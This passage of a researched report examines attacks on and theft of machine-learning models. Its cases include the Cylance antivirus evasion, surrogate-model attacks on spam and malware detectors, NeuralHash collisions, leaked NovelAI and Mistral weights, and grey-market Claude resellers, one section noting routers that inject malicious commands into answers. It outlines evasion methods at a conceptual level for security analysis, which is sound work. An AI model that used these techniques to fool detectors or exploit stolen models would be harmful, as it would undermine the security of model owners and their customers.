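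They found that the model gave too much weight to certain harmless pieces of text. Adding these to a malicious file raised its score from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 for the most dangerous files to 1,000 for the safest. The method worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance measured a 50% success rate in internal tests, and concludes that the attack took little effort at either rate.

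BlackBerry (2019) disputed the researchers' claim that the bypass was "universal" but began fixing it within three days. It added checks for tampering and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, then hired an outside laboratory to test the fix (BlackBerry, *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*, 2019). Skylight Cyber reported in September that the method still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar tricks, and advised customers not to rely on machine learning alone.

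Companies have also run such tests on themselves. According to MITRE, an internal team at Microsoft broke into the company's network, copied the model behind one of its Azure services along with the training data, and prepared inputs offline that then fooled the service. Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of their own malware detectors using only its verdicts and the part of the product that measures files on the user's computer. They trained a surrogate model on the verdicts and used its gradients to alter malicious files.

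| Target | What the testers used | Reported result on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's spam engine, 2019 | A surrogate trained on leaked scores | Better scores, no success rate |
| Cylance's antivirus program, 2019 | The original model, inside the product | Close to 90% of 384 files evaded it, or 50% in Cylance's tests |
| A Microsoft Azure service, 2020 | The original model, copied from the network | The attack succeeded, no success rate |
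| Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 | A surrogate trained on verdicts | Most altered files evaded it |

The Cylance result is much better documented than the Proofpoint one, but it doesn't show how useful a surrogate is, because the researchers had the real model and didn't have to rely on an imperfect copy. They also needed little mathematics. They described themselves as "not AI experts" and found the weakness by reading code and guessing.

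### How common such attacks are

The people who build and protect these systems worry more about other attacks than about model theft. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that the largest concern was poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from. Model theft received six mentions. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. Poisoning was the only attack that several respondents had witnessed.

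These surveys measure what people worry about or have noticed, which may differ from what happens. Many respondents knew little about the subject. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) notes that most of the engineers and incident responders in the study by Kumar and colleagues lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. It also cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues that found low awareness of the threats among 72 practitioners. Through its own interviews, it aims to test whether people's concern depends on their background in security, machine learning or privacy. If it does, a survey's ranking of threats depends partly on who answered.

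Of the first 17 cases in MITRE's catalogue, 12 are exercises and five are incidents. In at least five of the exercises, the testers prepared their attack on a surrogate model or on the original. None of the five incidents involved an attack prepared this way. The catalogue probably overstates the share of exercises, because criminals, unlike researchers, usually don't publish their methods. Still, the incidents it includes tend to be simpler than the exercises.

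Two frauds that used those simpler methods took in millions of dollars, and neither required a copy of the model. MITRE reports that two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million with fake invoices. In California, a man used forged driving licences, with photos of himself in wigs, to get past an identity check and collect at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

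Apruzzese and colleagues argued for this view in a 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They wrote that criminals look for the easiest method that works, and that simple tricks often work. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes pages, found in a commercial detector's logs, that unknown attackers had altered to evade it. Such alterations can be very basic, as in the cropped and blurred phishing pages that NIST described.

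The low cost of sending email supports the argument. In the example above, an attacker who wants 1,000 scam messages to arrive can send 100,000 without a copy or about 33,000 with one. The extra 67,000 messages cost almost nothing, so most spammers have little reason to build a copy. A copy is much more useful to someone who wants to reach one finance director with one convincing message, because it improves the chance that the first attempt gets through, and sending more messages would give the attack away.

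Those careful attacks are also the hardest to observe. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes that work "difficult to mitigate". In the Proofpoint case, building the copy required no traffic except old business emails, each of which would look harmless on its own. Pearce added that many machine-learning systems keep no security logs.

This makes the lack of known incidents weaker evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is not evidence that they are common. If criminals used copies on a large scale, filters should start missing more spam, and a filter's owner could notice the increase without knowing its cause. Proofpoint says it continually checks its models against messages that its analysts confirm the models missed. A few targeted attacks a year would probably not show up in those checks.

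Taking a security product apart has also become easier since the surveys of 2020 and 2022. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports on tests at the security consultancy TrustedSec of five commercial products that protect computers. With language models, work that used to take skilled analysts weeks took days, although people still had to check the results. Owners can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, but Elze expects attackers to benefit sooner. Attackers can use a weakness as soon as they find it, while a fix has to be tested and released gradually before it reaches every customer.

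## Models taken from phones: Apple's NeuralHash and Android apps

Skylight Cyber could test files on Cylance's real model because the antivirus program ran on customers' own computers. Phone apps that run models offline are exposed in the same way, since the weights are on the customer's phone. Encrypting the weights gives only limited protection because the phone must decrypt them before running the model.

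An attacker who gets the weights this way has white-box access without sending the owner any queries, and can test each altered picture on the same model that other customers' phones run. Developers accept the risk because a model on the phone uses none of their server time, works offline and lets users keep their photos private.

The best-known model taken from a phone is NeuralHash, which Apple designed to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Apple did not sell NeuralHash, so it lost no sales when the model was copied, but a copy could help someone attack the system Apple planned to build around it. Android developers often pay for the models in their apps, so stealing one of those models can also deprive its owner of licence fees.

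### How NeuralHash compares pictures

In early August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check the photos users upload to iCloud, its online storage service, against a list of known abuse images. Each iPhone would reduce a photo to a hash, a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint, and compare it with the hashes on the list. The plan relied on a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, as long as the picture looks the same to a person. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it would miss a resized copy of a listed image.

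*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeuralHash computes a picture's hash. A neural network with 1.8 million weights turns the picture into 128 numbers that describe its content. The system then multiplies these numbers by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results. It does this 96 times, with a different set of weights each time, and records a 1 if the total is above zero and a 0 otherwise. The hash is the resulting string of 96 ones and zeros.

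Suppose a much smaller version describes a picture with two numbers, a and b, and computes three totals: a − b, a + 2b, and b. Each positive total adds a 1 to the hash, and each negative total adds a 0. A photo with a = 0.5 and b = −0.2 gives totals of 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2, so its hash is 110. A resized copy with b = −0.22 gives 0.72, 0.06 and −0.22, so the hash is still 110. If an attacker alters the photo until b = −0.26, the second total drops to −0.02 and the hash becomes 100.

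An attacker can change a picture's hash by pushing just one of its 96 totals across zero. To cause a false alarm, the attacker needs a collision, which is two different pictures with the same hash. Each of the 96 totals must then be on the same side of zero for both pictures.

Apple expected some accidental collisions. Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed an error rate of one in a million and planned to examine an account only after about 30 matches. At that rate, if errors are independent, a user with five million photos would have five false matches on average, and the chance of reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

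That calculation does not cover someone who makes false matches on purpose. For this case, Apple planned to recheck matched pictures on its servers with a second perceptual hash. Human reviewers would then look at low-resolution versions before Apple reported anyone.

### The collisions of August 2021

NeuralHash was already on people's phones before the announcement, in iOS 14.3. On 17 August (according to OSnews) or 18 August (according to Vice), someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar posted a reconstruction of it on GitHub. Within hours another user, Cory Cornelius, had produced two clearly different images with the same hash. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported both events on 18 August. A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) added two pairs of unaltered ImageNet pictures, each pair sharing a hash.

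Apple told Vice that this was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one for iCloud. It also pointed to the second check on its servers and said it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. In its design document, Apple had invited security researchers to inspect the code, so it is debatable whether anyone stole this model.

Experts disagreed about how much the collisions mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought an attacker could only "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concluded "Not much", since collisions in such a system were no surprise.

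Struppek and colleagues then measured how reliably someone with the weights could fool the model. They used a copy taken from a Mac, whose hashes for 100,000 photos differed from those of another reconstruction by a single bit. They used 20,580 dog photos in place of the list of abuse images. For each of 10,000 other photos, they found the dog photo with the nearest hash, then altered the first photo until the two hashes matched.

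They succeeded with 90.81% of the photos after an average of about 1,200 rounds of small changes. Most of the altered photos had patches of colour, some conspicuous and others hard to notice.

Changing a photo's hash was easier. It worked on every photo, usually within a few rounds, and the alterations were almost invisible. Altering only the edges of objects worked 99.95% of the time, and altering as few pixels as possible worked 98.21% of the time. The main attack still worked on every photo when the researchers required at least half of the hash's bits to change. They tested this because changing one bit might not be enough to escape a system that also accepts near matches.

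The weights mattered less for hiding a picture than these rates suggest. Struppek and colleagues found that ordinary photo editing, which requires no access to the model, also changed many bits of the hash. The weights mainly let an attacker change those bits without visibly changing the picture. They were much more useful for collisions. If all hashes were equally likely, only about one unaltered photo in 2⁹⁶, a number with 29 digits, would match a chosen hash.

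A collision alone would not have led to a false accusation. The attacker would need the hash of an image on Apple's list, which Apple encrypted, or would have to possess abuse images and hash those. About 30 altered pictures would then have to reach the victim's iCloud account and also match under a second hash whose workings were secret. Struppek and colleagues did not test how often pictures made for NeuralHash would also match under another hash. Even if they often did, human reviewers would still have checked them.

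Apple's point about the second check was therefore stronger than its point about the final version. Struppek and colleagues argue that an updated NeuralHash would very likely have the same weaknesses, because the attacker would have the updated model too. But the second check would examine only pictures that NeuralHash had already matched, so it offered no protection against pictures altered to avoid a match.

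### Why Apple dropped the plan

On 3 September 2021, about two and a half weeks after the first collision, Apple postponed the plan. Fortune (2021) quotes the company as citing "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others". The researchers may have included those who found the collisions, but many others had also objected. The digital-rights group EFF, for example, had called Apple's child-safety features "a backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship".

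Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022. In a statement reproduced by Gizmodo, Apple said that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data". CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) attributed the decision to the backlash over privacy.

Apple (2023) gave its fullest explanation in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group that wanted the company to revive the plan. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It also feared demands to search for other material, such as political content, and to scan encrypted messages. It added that scanning systems make mistakes, and that parents on other platforms had got into trouble over innocent pictures of their babies. Apple did not mention NeuralHash or its collisions in the letter.

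The collisions probably made the plan harder to defend, but there is little reason to think they were decisive. Apple had designed the system assuming that outsiders would study the model, and most of its stated reasons for dropping the plan would apply even to a scanner that no one could fool. None of these sources gives a figure for what Apple spent on the plan or lost by dropping it.

NeuralHash itself stayed on Apple's devices. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that Apple had not disclosed what NeuralHash was currently used for, and that a newer version had apparently been on Macs since early 2024. They hashed 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 collisions between different-looking pictures, the first after about 70,000 photos. They found none in the same number of pictures without people. Apple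 reproduced their results and told them it was looking for solutions.

These results do not directly contradict Apple's figure of three errors in 100 million, because Apple compared photos with a fixed list, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared every photo with every other, about 20 billion pairs. The results do show that faces collide far more easily than other subjects. The newer version had a similar rate of accidental collisions. Because the photos were unaltered, the test does not show whether attacks that use the weights would work as well on the newer version as they did in 2021.

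### Unprotected models in Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) scanned 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores to find out how many developers leave their models exposed. Of the 1,468 apps found to run models on the phone, 602 (41%) did not encrypt them. Counted by model, 4,254 of 6,522 (65%) were unprotected. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores.

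Encryption often failed to protect models too. Sun and colleagues tested 82 apps whose models seemed to be encrypted. They got 29 of the apps to run the models, and recovered a readable model from 18 of those. Developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, so the 18 models appeared with the same protection in 347 apps.

The researchers contacted 12 companies about the leaks, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not known what damage a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

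Some unprotected models are not worth stealing because a thief could get them legally. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) scanned 63,112 apps on Google Play and found 394 with models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. Of the 1,345 models in these apps, 1,120 were unchanged copies of Google's standard models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. The 65% that Sun and colleagues found unprotected may also include many legally available models.

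### What a stolen app model is worth

Sun and colleagues made one of the few attempts to estimate the monetary value of model theft, starting with what a thief would save. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. A developer who took the model, or someone else's licence file, would avoid that fee.

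A developer could also build a model instead of buying one. For this, Sun and colleagues assumed the following costs:

- $9,000 to label 750,000 pictures at 1.2 cents each
- $725,000 for five engineers working for a year
- $38,040 for a year of storage and computing

The total is $772,040, of which 94% is salaries. A team of two engineers would reduce it to about $337,000, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed number of engineers.

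The larger figure also overstates what most thieves would save, because a thief saves only the price of the cheaper legal option. A developer who can buy a licence for $50,000 a year has no reason to spend $772,040 on a new model, since that money would buy 15 years of licences. Only someone who could not get a licence, perhaps a competitor of the supplier, would save the full cost of development.

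The estimate of the owner's loss has much less evidence behind it. Sun and colleagues argue that a rival with a stolen model could charge less and take customers, and that each lost customer would cost a supplier at least $10,000, the price of a package covering up to 10,000 devices. They also report that SenseTime, another Chinese supplier, had more than 700 customers and partners and revenue of $750 million in 2019. That works out at up to about $1.1 million each, so losing one customer could cost far more than $10,000. The researchers do not estimate how many customers a supplier would lose, so the losses in the millions they warn of are possible rather than measured.

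The study found one sign of actual unpaid use. In 60 cases, different apps shared a single licence, and one licence appeared 12 times. If 12 separate companies were using that licence and 11 of them should have bought their own, the supplier was missing $550,000 to $2.2 million a year at Face++'s prices. If only three of the 11 would have paid, it lost $150,000 to $600,000 a year in sales.

Even that depends on whether the users were separate companies. Sun and colleagues describe them as 12 companies in one place and 12 apps in another, and one company may be entitled to use its licence in several apps. They call the sharing a likely sign of illegal use, but do not report that any supplier confirmed it.

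A leaked model can also put the customers of many apps at risk. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with models for liveness detection, which check that a real person is in front of the camera rather than, for example, a photograph. Lenders use such checks to approve loans over the phone. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so an attacker who learned to fool it could try the same trick on all of them. As with a copied spam filter, others would suffer the first loss, in this case the lender or the person whose identity the attacker used.

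### Attacks prepared on models from apps

A model file from an app is slightly less useful to an attacker than full white-box access. TensorFlow Lite files let a phone run a model but not compute its gradients, and Google had abandoned its tool for converting them back. Struppek and colleagues rebuilt NeuralHash by hand, but Huang and Chen wanted a method that worked on many apps.

Many app developers, like the makers of the BERT classifiers, start from a free public model. The researchers compared an app's model with public ones to identify which model the developer had started from and how much of it had changed. They then trained a similar model, or surrogate, from the same starting point to distinguish just one of the app's categories from one other, and used it to alter pictures. They had already seen the original's design and weights when they built this surrogate.

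Huang and Chen first tested this on models they had trained themselves, with 50 pictures per test. The table shows how many altered pictures fooled the original. For the last column, they trained the similar model to distinguish the chosen category from the one the original most often confused with it.

| Original's task and public starting point | Public model alone | Similar model | Similar model, most-confused category |
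|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, MobileNetV2 | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Flowers, ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Everyday objects, MobileNetV2 | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 | 34% | 72% | 78% |

An attacker using only the public model would fool the traffic-sign model 34% of the time, so the information from the app accounts for 44 of the 78 percentage points. The attacker would have to know or guess which public model to use, but that would often be easy, since 24 of the 56 adapted models that Huang and Chen found in real apps came from two versions of MobileNet.

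They then attacked 53 real apps that used such adapted models and fooled 38 of them (72%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. This percentage cannot be compared with those in the table because it is a share of apps, while theirs are shares of pictures. Some attacks failed because the app did not include a list of the model's categories, and others because the researchers could not find enough pictures for a rare task, such as recognising prostate cancer. In an earlier study, *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen fooled all ten of the apps they attacked by finding similar public models.

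### Original weights compared with surrogates

With the original weights, Struppek and colleagues changed the hashes of 98% to 100% of photos. Of the pictures prepared on the similar models in the table, 12% to 78% fooled the originals. Attacks prepared on surrogates trained only on a service's answers had success rates from 11%, for some attacks on translators, to 96%, for handwritten digits. The ranges overlap so much that they might suggest having the weights adds little.

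The size of the alterations explains part of the overlap. Papernot and colleagues changed every pixel of their digits by 30% of the range from black to white. In the main attack on NeuralHash, the most altered pixel in each picture changed by less than 0.5% of that range on average. The attack using the original weights thus succeeded equally often with far smaller changes, as the linear model of altered pictures would predict.

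But the tasks also differ. Flipping one bit of a 96-bit hash may be easier than making a model read a 3 as an 8, and forcing a collision is probably harder than either. A fair test would attack the same model twice, once using its own weights and once using a surrogate, and allow the same alterations each time. Neither Struppek and colleagues nor Huang and Chen did this.

An attack's success rate also matters less on a phone than on a paid service. Suppose 20% of an attacker's altered pictures fool an app. The attacker can test 5,000 of them on a phone at home, without paying a fee or leaving a trace, and then use only the 1,000 that work. An attacker who cannot read a protected model can use the same free access to train a surrogate on the app's outputs, as *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* did for ten popular apps. If the developer finds out and replaces the model, the update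 delivers the new weights to the attacker's phone too.

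## The leak of NovelAI's paid image generator (2022)

NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing stories and making anime-style pictures, kept its model weights on its own servers rather than on customers' phones, but they were still stolen. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later someone broke into the company's code repositories, and by the following week people were running the generator at home for free.

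The thieves took a product that people were paying for. Nobody knows how much NovelAI lost, because nobody counted the people who used the free copy or asked whether they would have subscribed.

### What the company sold and what got out

NovelAI's plans cost $10, $15 or $25 a month, and the most expensive included unlimited normal-sized pictures. Demand was heavy from the start. Nieman Lab reports that a rush of users overwhelmed the servers and forced the company to pause the service for emergency maintenance.

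The company said publicly that on 6 October someone had gained access to its GitHub account, where it kept its code, and to other storage. It described the leaked material as proprietary software and source code. The copyright complaints it sent to websites that autumn show that the weights leaked too, because they refer to leaked "checkpoint" files, which hold a model's weights.

The generator was small enough to spread easily. NovelAI had built it from Stable Diffusion, a free image model with about a billion weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up roughly 4 gigabytes, about 1/200 the size of Llama 3 405B.

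### Running the generator at home

The leaked weights alone did not reproduce the paid service's pictures. In an October 2022 post, NovelAI said it had changed Stable Diffusion's design and training. One change was to the output it used from the text encoder, the part that turns a user's request into numbers. Stable Diffusion used the numbers from the encoder's last layer, while NovelAI used those from the layer before. Someone who loaded the leaked weights into ordinary Stable Diffusion software would therefore give the model the wrong numbers and get worse pictures.

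Within five days, users could reproduce the output of NovelAI's full model using a popular free program called Stable Diffusion web UI, but they could only partly reproduce that of its "curated" model, which avoided sexual images. *NovelAI Tutorial* (2022), an anonymous guide, records their progress from 9 to 11 October. According to novelai.dev, a Chinese community site, the program ran on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory by 10 October.

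A new option on 11 October brought the results even closer to those of the paid service. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A number called the seed determines the noise, and some methods add fresh noise at each step. NovelAI shifted the seed for the added noise by 31,337. The new option let users enter the same shift, so the same request and seed gave almost the same picture at home as on the paid service. Users checked their settings with the "Hello Asuka" test, generating a standard picture of an anime character and comparing it with the official version.

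In the break-even formula for copying a model through its API, the leak reduced the query fees to zero and replaced the training expense with perhaps an evening of adjusting settings. Running the copy was also cheap. If a picture takes 20 seconds on a graphics card that draws 200 watts, a thousand pictures use about 20 cents' worth of electricity. A user who already owned a suitable card could save nearly the whole subscription fee, but buying one for $400 cost as much as 16 months of the best plan.

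### What others did with the leak

Free software made the leaked weights much more useful, but its developers did not necessarily take part in the theft. Some people accused the web UI's developer, known as AUTOMATIC1111, of copying leaked code, which he denied. According to novelai.dev, the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit removed his project from its pinned guide on 13 October.

The evidence that people passed on the stolen files is firmer. GitHub (2022) published a complaint dated 30 November from NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, against one project and 23 copies of it. The project linked to the leaked software and contained part of the company's server code, called hydra. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before.

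Others helped people who had no suitable graphics card by sharing notebooks on Colab, a Google service that runs programs on Google's computers through a browser. On 12 November Anlatan sent Google two complaints about notebooks that it said were distributing the leaked weights. A thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces both complaints. Hugging Face also received a complaint, which its *takedown-notices* lists under 22 November.

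The complaints came too late to stop the leak from spreading. By 19 October, novelai.dev was reporting that download links had begun to fail and asking readers to share spare copies.

It is less certain which later models descend from the leak. Hobbyists often make new models by merging two existing ones, which means averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the first model and 0.40 in the second, a merge that takes 30% from the first and 70% from the second sets it to 0.43. Merging takes minutes and requires no training. It works when both models were developed from the same one, in this case Stable Diffusion, because each weight still has roughly the same function in both.

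Many users believed that Anything V3, a popular free anime model, came from the leak. A user in the Hugging Face thread made that accusation and linked to what they called a confession by the publisher, but other users dismissed it as spam. The complaints reproduced in the thread concern NovelAI's own files, not Anything V3. Another user, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, raised the same complaints in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, a thread about the OrangeMixs family of merged models. The post is now hidden, and the models' maker closed the thread.

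Someone with the files could test these claims by subtracting Stable Diffusion's weights from both the leaked model and the suspect one, then comparing the differences. Two developers working separately would be very unlikely to change hundreds of millions of weights in the same directions.

Whether Anything V3 came from the leak matters for NovelAI's loss because websites offered the model's pictures to people who could not run it themselves. If it did, some of those sites were competing with NovelAI using its own work. The Colab notebooks are the only hosted use documented in the company's complaints.

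### Estimating the lost subscriptions

The revenue that NovelAI lost to the leak is roughly

U × s × m × P

where U is the number of people who used the leaked model or its descendants, s is the share who would otherwise have subscribed, m is the number of months they would have paid for, and P is the monthly price. The table gives a low and a high estimate.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
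| People who used the leak | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who would have subscribed | 2% | 10% |
| Months each would have paid for | 3 | 13 |
| Monthly price | $10 | $25 |
| Lost revenue | $12,000 | $6.5 million |

Only the prices are known. The other figures are guesses, and because they are multiplied together, the high estimate is more than 500 times the low one. With values in between, such as 60,000 users of whom 5% would have paid $15 a month for six months, the estimate is $270,000.

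The number of months over which the leak displaced sales depends on when a free model developed without the leak became good enough to replace NovelAI's. The low estimate assumes that this happened by January 2023. The high estimate runs until November 2023, when NovelAI released a much better version. If Anything V3 came from the leak, its popularity does not show that independent free models had caught up, and it would be one of the ways the leak continued to displace sales.

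The high estimate implies 20,000 lost subscribers. CoreWeave, which rented computers to NovelAI, said the whole service had 40,000 users in October 2021, before it offered image generation. Losing half that number is possible, since the image generator drew far more attention than the writing tools had, but it would be a large loss.

These figures are for revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller. In the first days the company could not serve the customers it had, so some people who used the leak then could not have used the paid service.

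A better estimate would need download counts, a survey of people who used the leak, and NovelAI's monthly subscriber numbers. Even the subscriber numbers would be hard to interpret, because the generator had been on sale for only three days before the leak and there was no earlier trend for comparison. Public posts don't help much either. By 13 October, artists and hobbyists had tagged 2,111 works "#NovelAI" on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, but the tag doesn't show which came from the paid service.

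### Whether the leak did lasting damage

NovelAI kept releasing image models after the leak. It released a new version of its model for drawing animal characters in November 2022, and in March 2023 Nvidia named Anlatan among the first companies to use its H100 chips through CoreWeave. On 15 November 2023 NovelAI released a new image model, built on a newer version of Stable Diffusion and trained on H100s. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide by a user, describes this model as much better than the free ones people could run at home.

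The new model gave people using the leaked one a reason to pay, since the stolen weights lacked its improvements. The company's spending on chips and new models shows that it survived the leak. But it does not publish its revenue, so it is unclear how much faster it might have grown without the leak.

Some users think the leak also advertised the service, and it could have introduced NovelAI to people who later paid for the convenience or the newer model. To offset the loss, the leak would have had to bring in 400 subscribers in the low case and 20,000 in the high case, paying as much and staying as long as those NovelAI lost. The low figure is easy to believe, but the high one would require one in ten of the leak's users to subscribe because of it. NovelAI was already a popular topic in Japan before the break-in, so much of the later interest may have had nothing to do with the leak.

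### The Mistral model that circulated as Miqu

Mistral, a French company that sells language models, reacted differently to a leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its output closely resembled that of Mistral's paid models. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, confirmed on X (formerly Twitter) that the model was Mistral's. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He suggested that the poster might credit the company, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

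The leaked Miqu file was quantised, which means its weights had been rounded to take up less space. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only about 44 at five bits. Running it still required two expensive graphics cards or tolerating slow output, so far fewer people could run Miqu than NovelAI's generator.

Mistral probably had less to lose than NovelAI, whose newest product leaked in the week it launched. Mensch said that Mistral had finished the main training of the leaked model in September 2023 and had made good progress since. The company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, in February 2024 and raised €600 million that June. The leak evidently did not put investors off, though neither event shows how many paying customers used Miqu instead. Mensch's admission also removed any doubt about where Miqu came from, whereas users of Anything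 V3 were still arguing about that model's origin months after its release.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent leaks from AI companies have involved code, not weights. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that in May 2026 hackers offered about 450 of Mistral's code projects for roughly $25,000 and threatened to publish them for free if nobody paid. The files came to about 5 gigabytes, far too little to hold a large language model. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* describes a theft of code and customer details from Suno, which sells AI-generated music. CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of code from its programming tool Claude Code. A competitor could learn from such code but could not use it to run the companies' models.

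Fireworks AI lost control of some weights in October 2026. The company runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers, so the weights on its machines may belong to them. Intruders first used stolen internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On 24 October, they broke in again through an outside company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights among the exposed data but attributes most of the damage to the second breach.

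Neither report names the models' owners or mentions anyone using the weights. An unfinished model has no customers, so the theft has displaced no sales so far. A thief who finished training a model could save part of the training cost and might later compete with the owner. That may not have been the aim, since the criminals behind such attacks mostly want credentials that let them resell access to models without copying them.

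Fireworks lost business almost at once. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disconnected its systems from Fireworks after learning of the breach. Notion left to protect its customers' data, not because a stolen model had become available for free, since it had been paying Fireworks to run models whose weights were already public. Neither company has said how much the contract was worth.

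## Unofficial resale of commercial language models

Unlike the hobbyists who ran NovelAI's generator at home, a reseller doesn't need a copy of the model's weights. It opens accounts with the model's owner, forwards its customers' questions to the owner's API, and charges for the answers. Some resellers have the owner's permission, but unofficial ones break the owner's terms of service. The cheapest unofficial resellers can charge less than the owner only because somebody else covers the cost or because customers don't get the model they paid for.

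When a reseller forwards questions to the real model, the owner can lose computing capacity as well as revenue, whereas a thief who runs stolen weights pays for the electricity. The forwarded questions occupy the owner's processors but bring in little or no money, so the owner has to buy more processors or make paying customers wait. A bad reseller can also damage the owner's reputation, since customers who get poor answers under a famous model's name may blame the model.

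### Proxy resellers

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so developers there often buy access through proxy services known as "transfer stations". The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also use this term in a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies. The customer sends a request to the reseller, whose software forwards it through one of many accounts and deducts the price from the customer's balance.

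Spreading traffic across many accounts makes each one look ordinary and limits the damage from a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests from AI companies collecting training data with those from unrelated customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operator of another platform regained access within days of a ban in May 2026.

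*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, puts the price of Claude tokens in China at as little as 10% of the usual rate. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found even lower prices, with median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest resellers on his list. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan (about $60), less than 2% of its value.

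A reseller that paid list price would lose money selling at 2% of that price. *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes several cheaper sources. Some resellers buy wholesale from authorised distributors. Others collect the free credits that model owners give to new business accounts, which come out of the owners' marketing budgets. Some employees of large companies also secretly sell access to their employer's cheap or unlimited supply, and the employer pays for that use.

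Nobody has measured the whole market, but it appears to be large. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in the resale business. 华尔街见闻 reported that profit margins could exceed 50% until a price war cut them and drove out many small operators. Some people reportedly made a million yuan a month, but much of that came from teaching others to start reselling businesses. Police have detained at least one operator.

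The lost revenue is probably much smaller than the resellers' turnover. A developer in China cannot buy Claude from Anthropic, so buying from a reseller displaces no sale, and Anthropic may earn something if the reseller pays for its accounts. Elsewhere, resellers do compete with the models' owners. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers that had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal. All the test requests came from the United States, where the official services were available.

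Customers take a risk too, because the reseller can read and change everything that passes through it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 intermediaries, of which nine inserted malicious commands into answers and 18 misused passwords or keys that customers had sent. Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers from the resellers they tested, but they sent only harmless test requests with no real passwords.

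### Shared subscriptions

Owners often sell a flat-rate monthly plan as well as charging by the token. The plan has usage limits, but most subscribers stay well below them, so the owner can set a fee that would not cover the heaviest use. A reseller can buy many plans and split each one among enough customers to use up its limit. 华尔街见闻 reports that some resellers put 20 people on each account. The American advisory accuses Chinese AI companies of similarly buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

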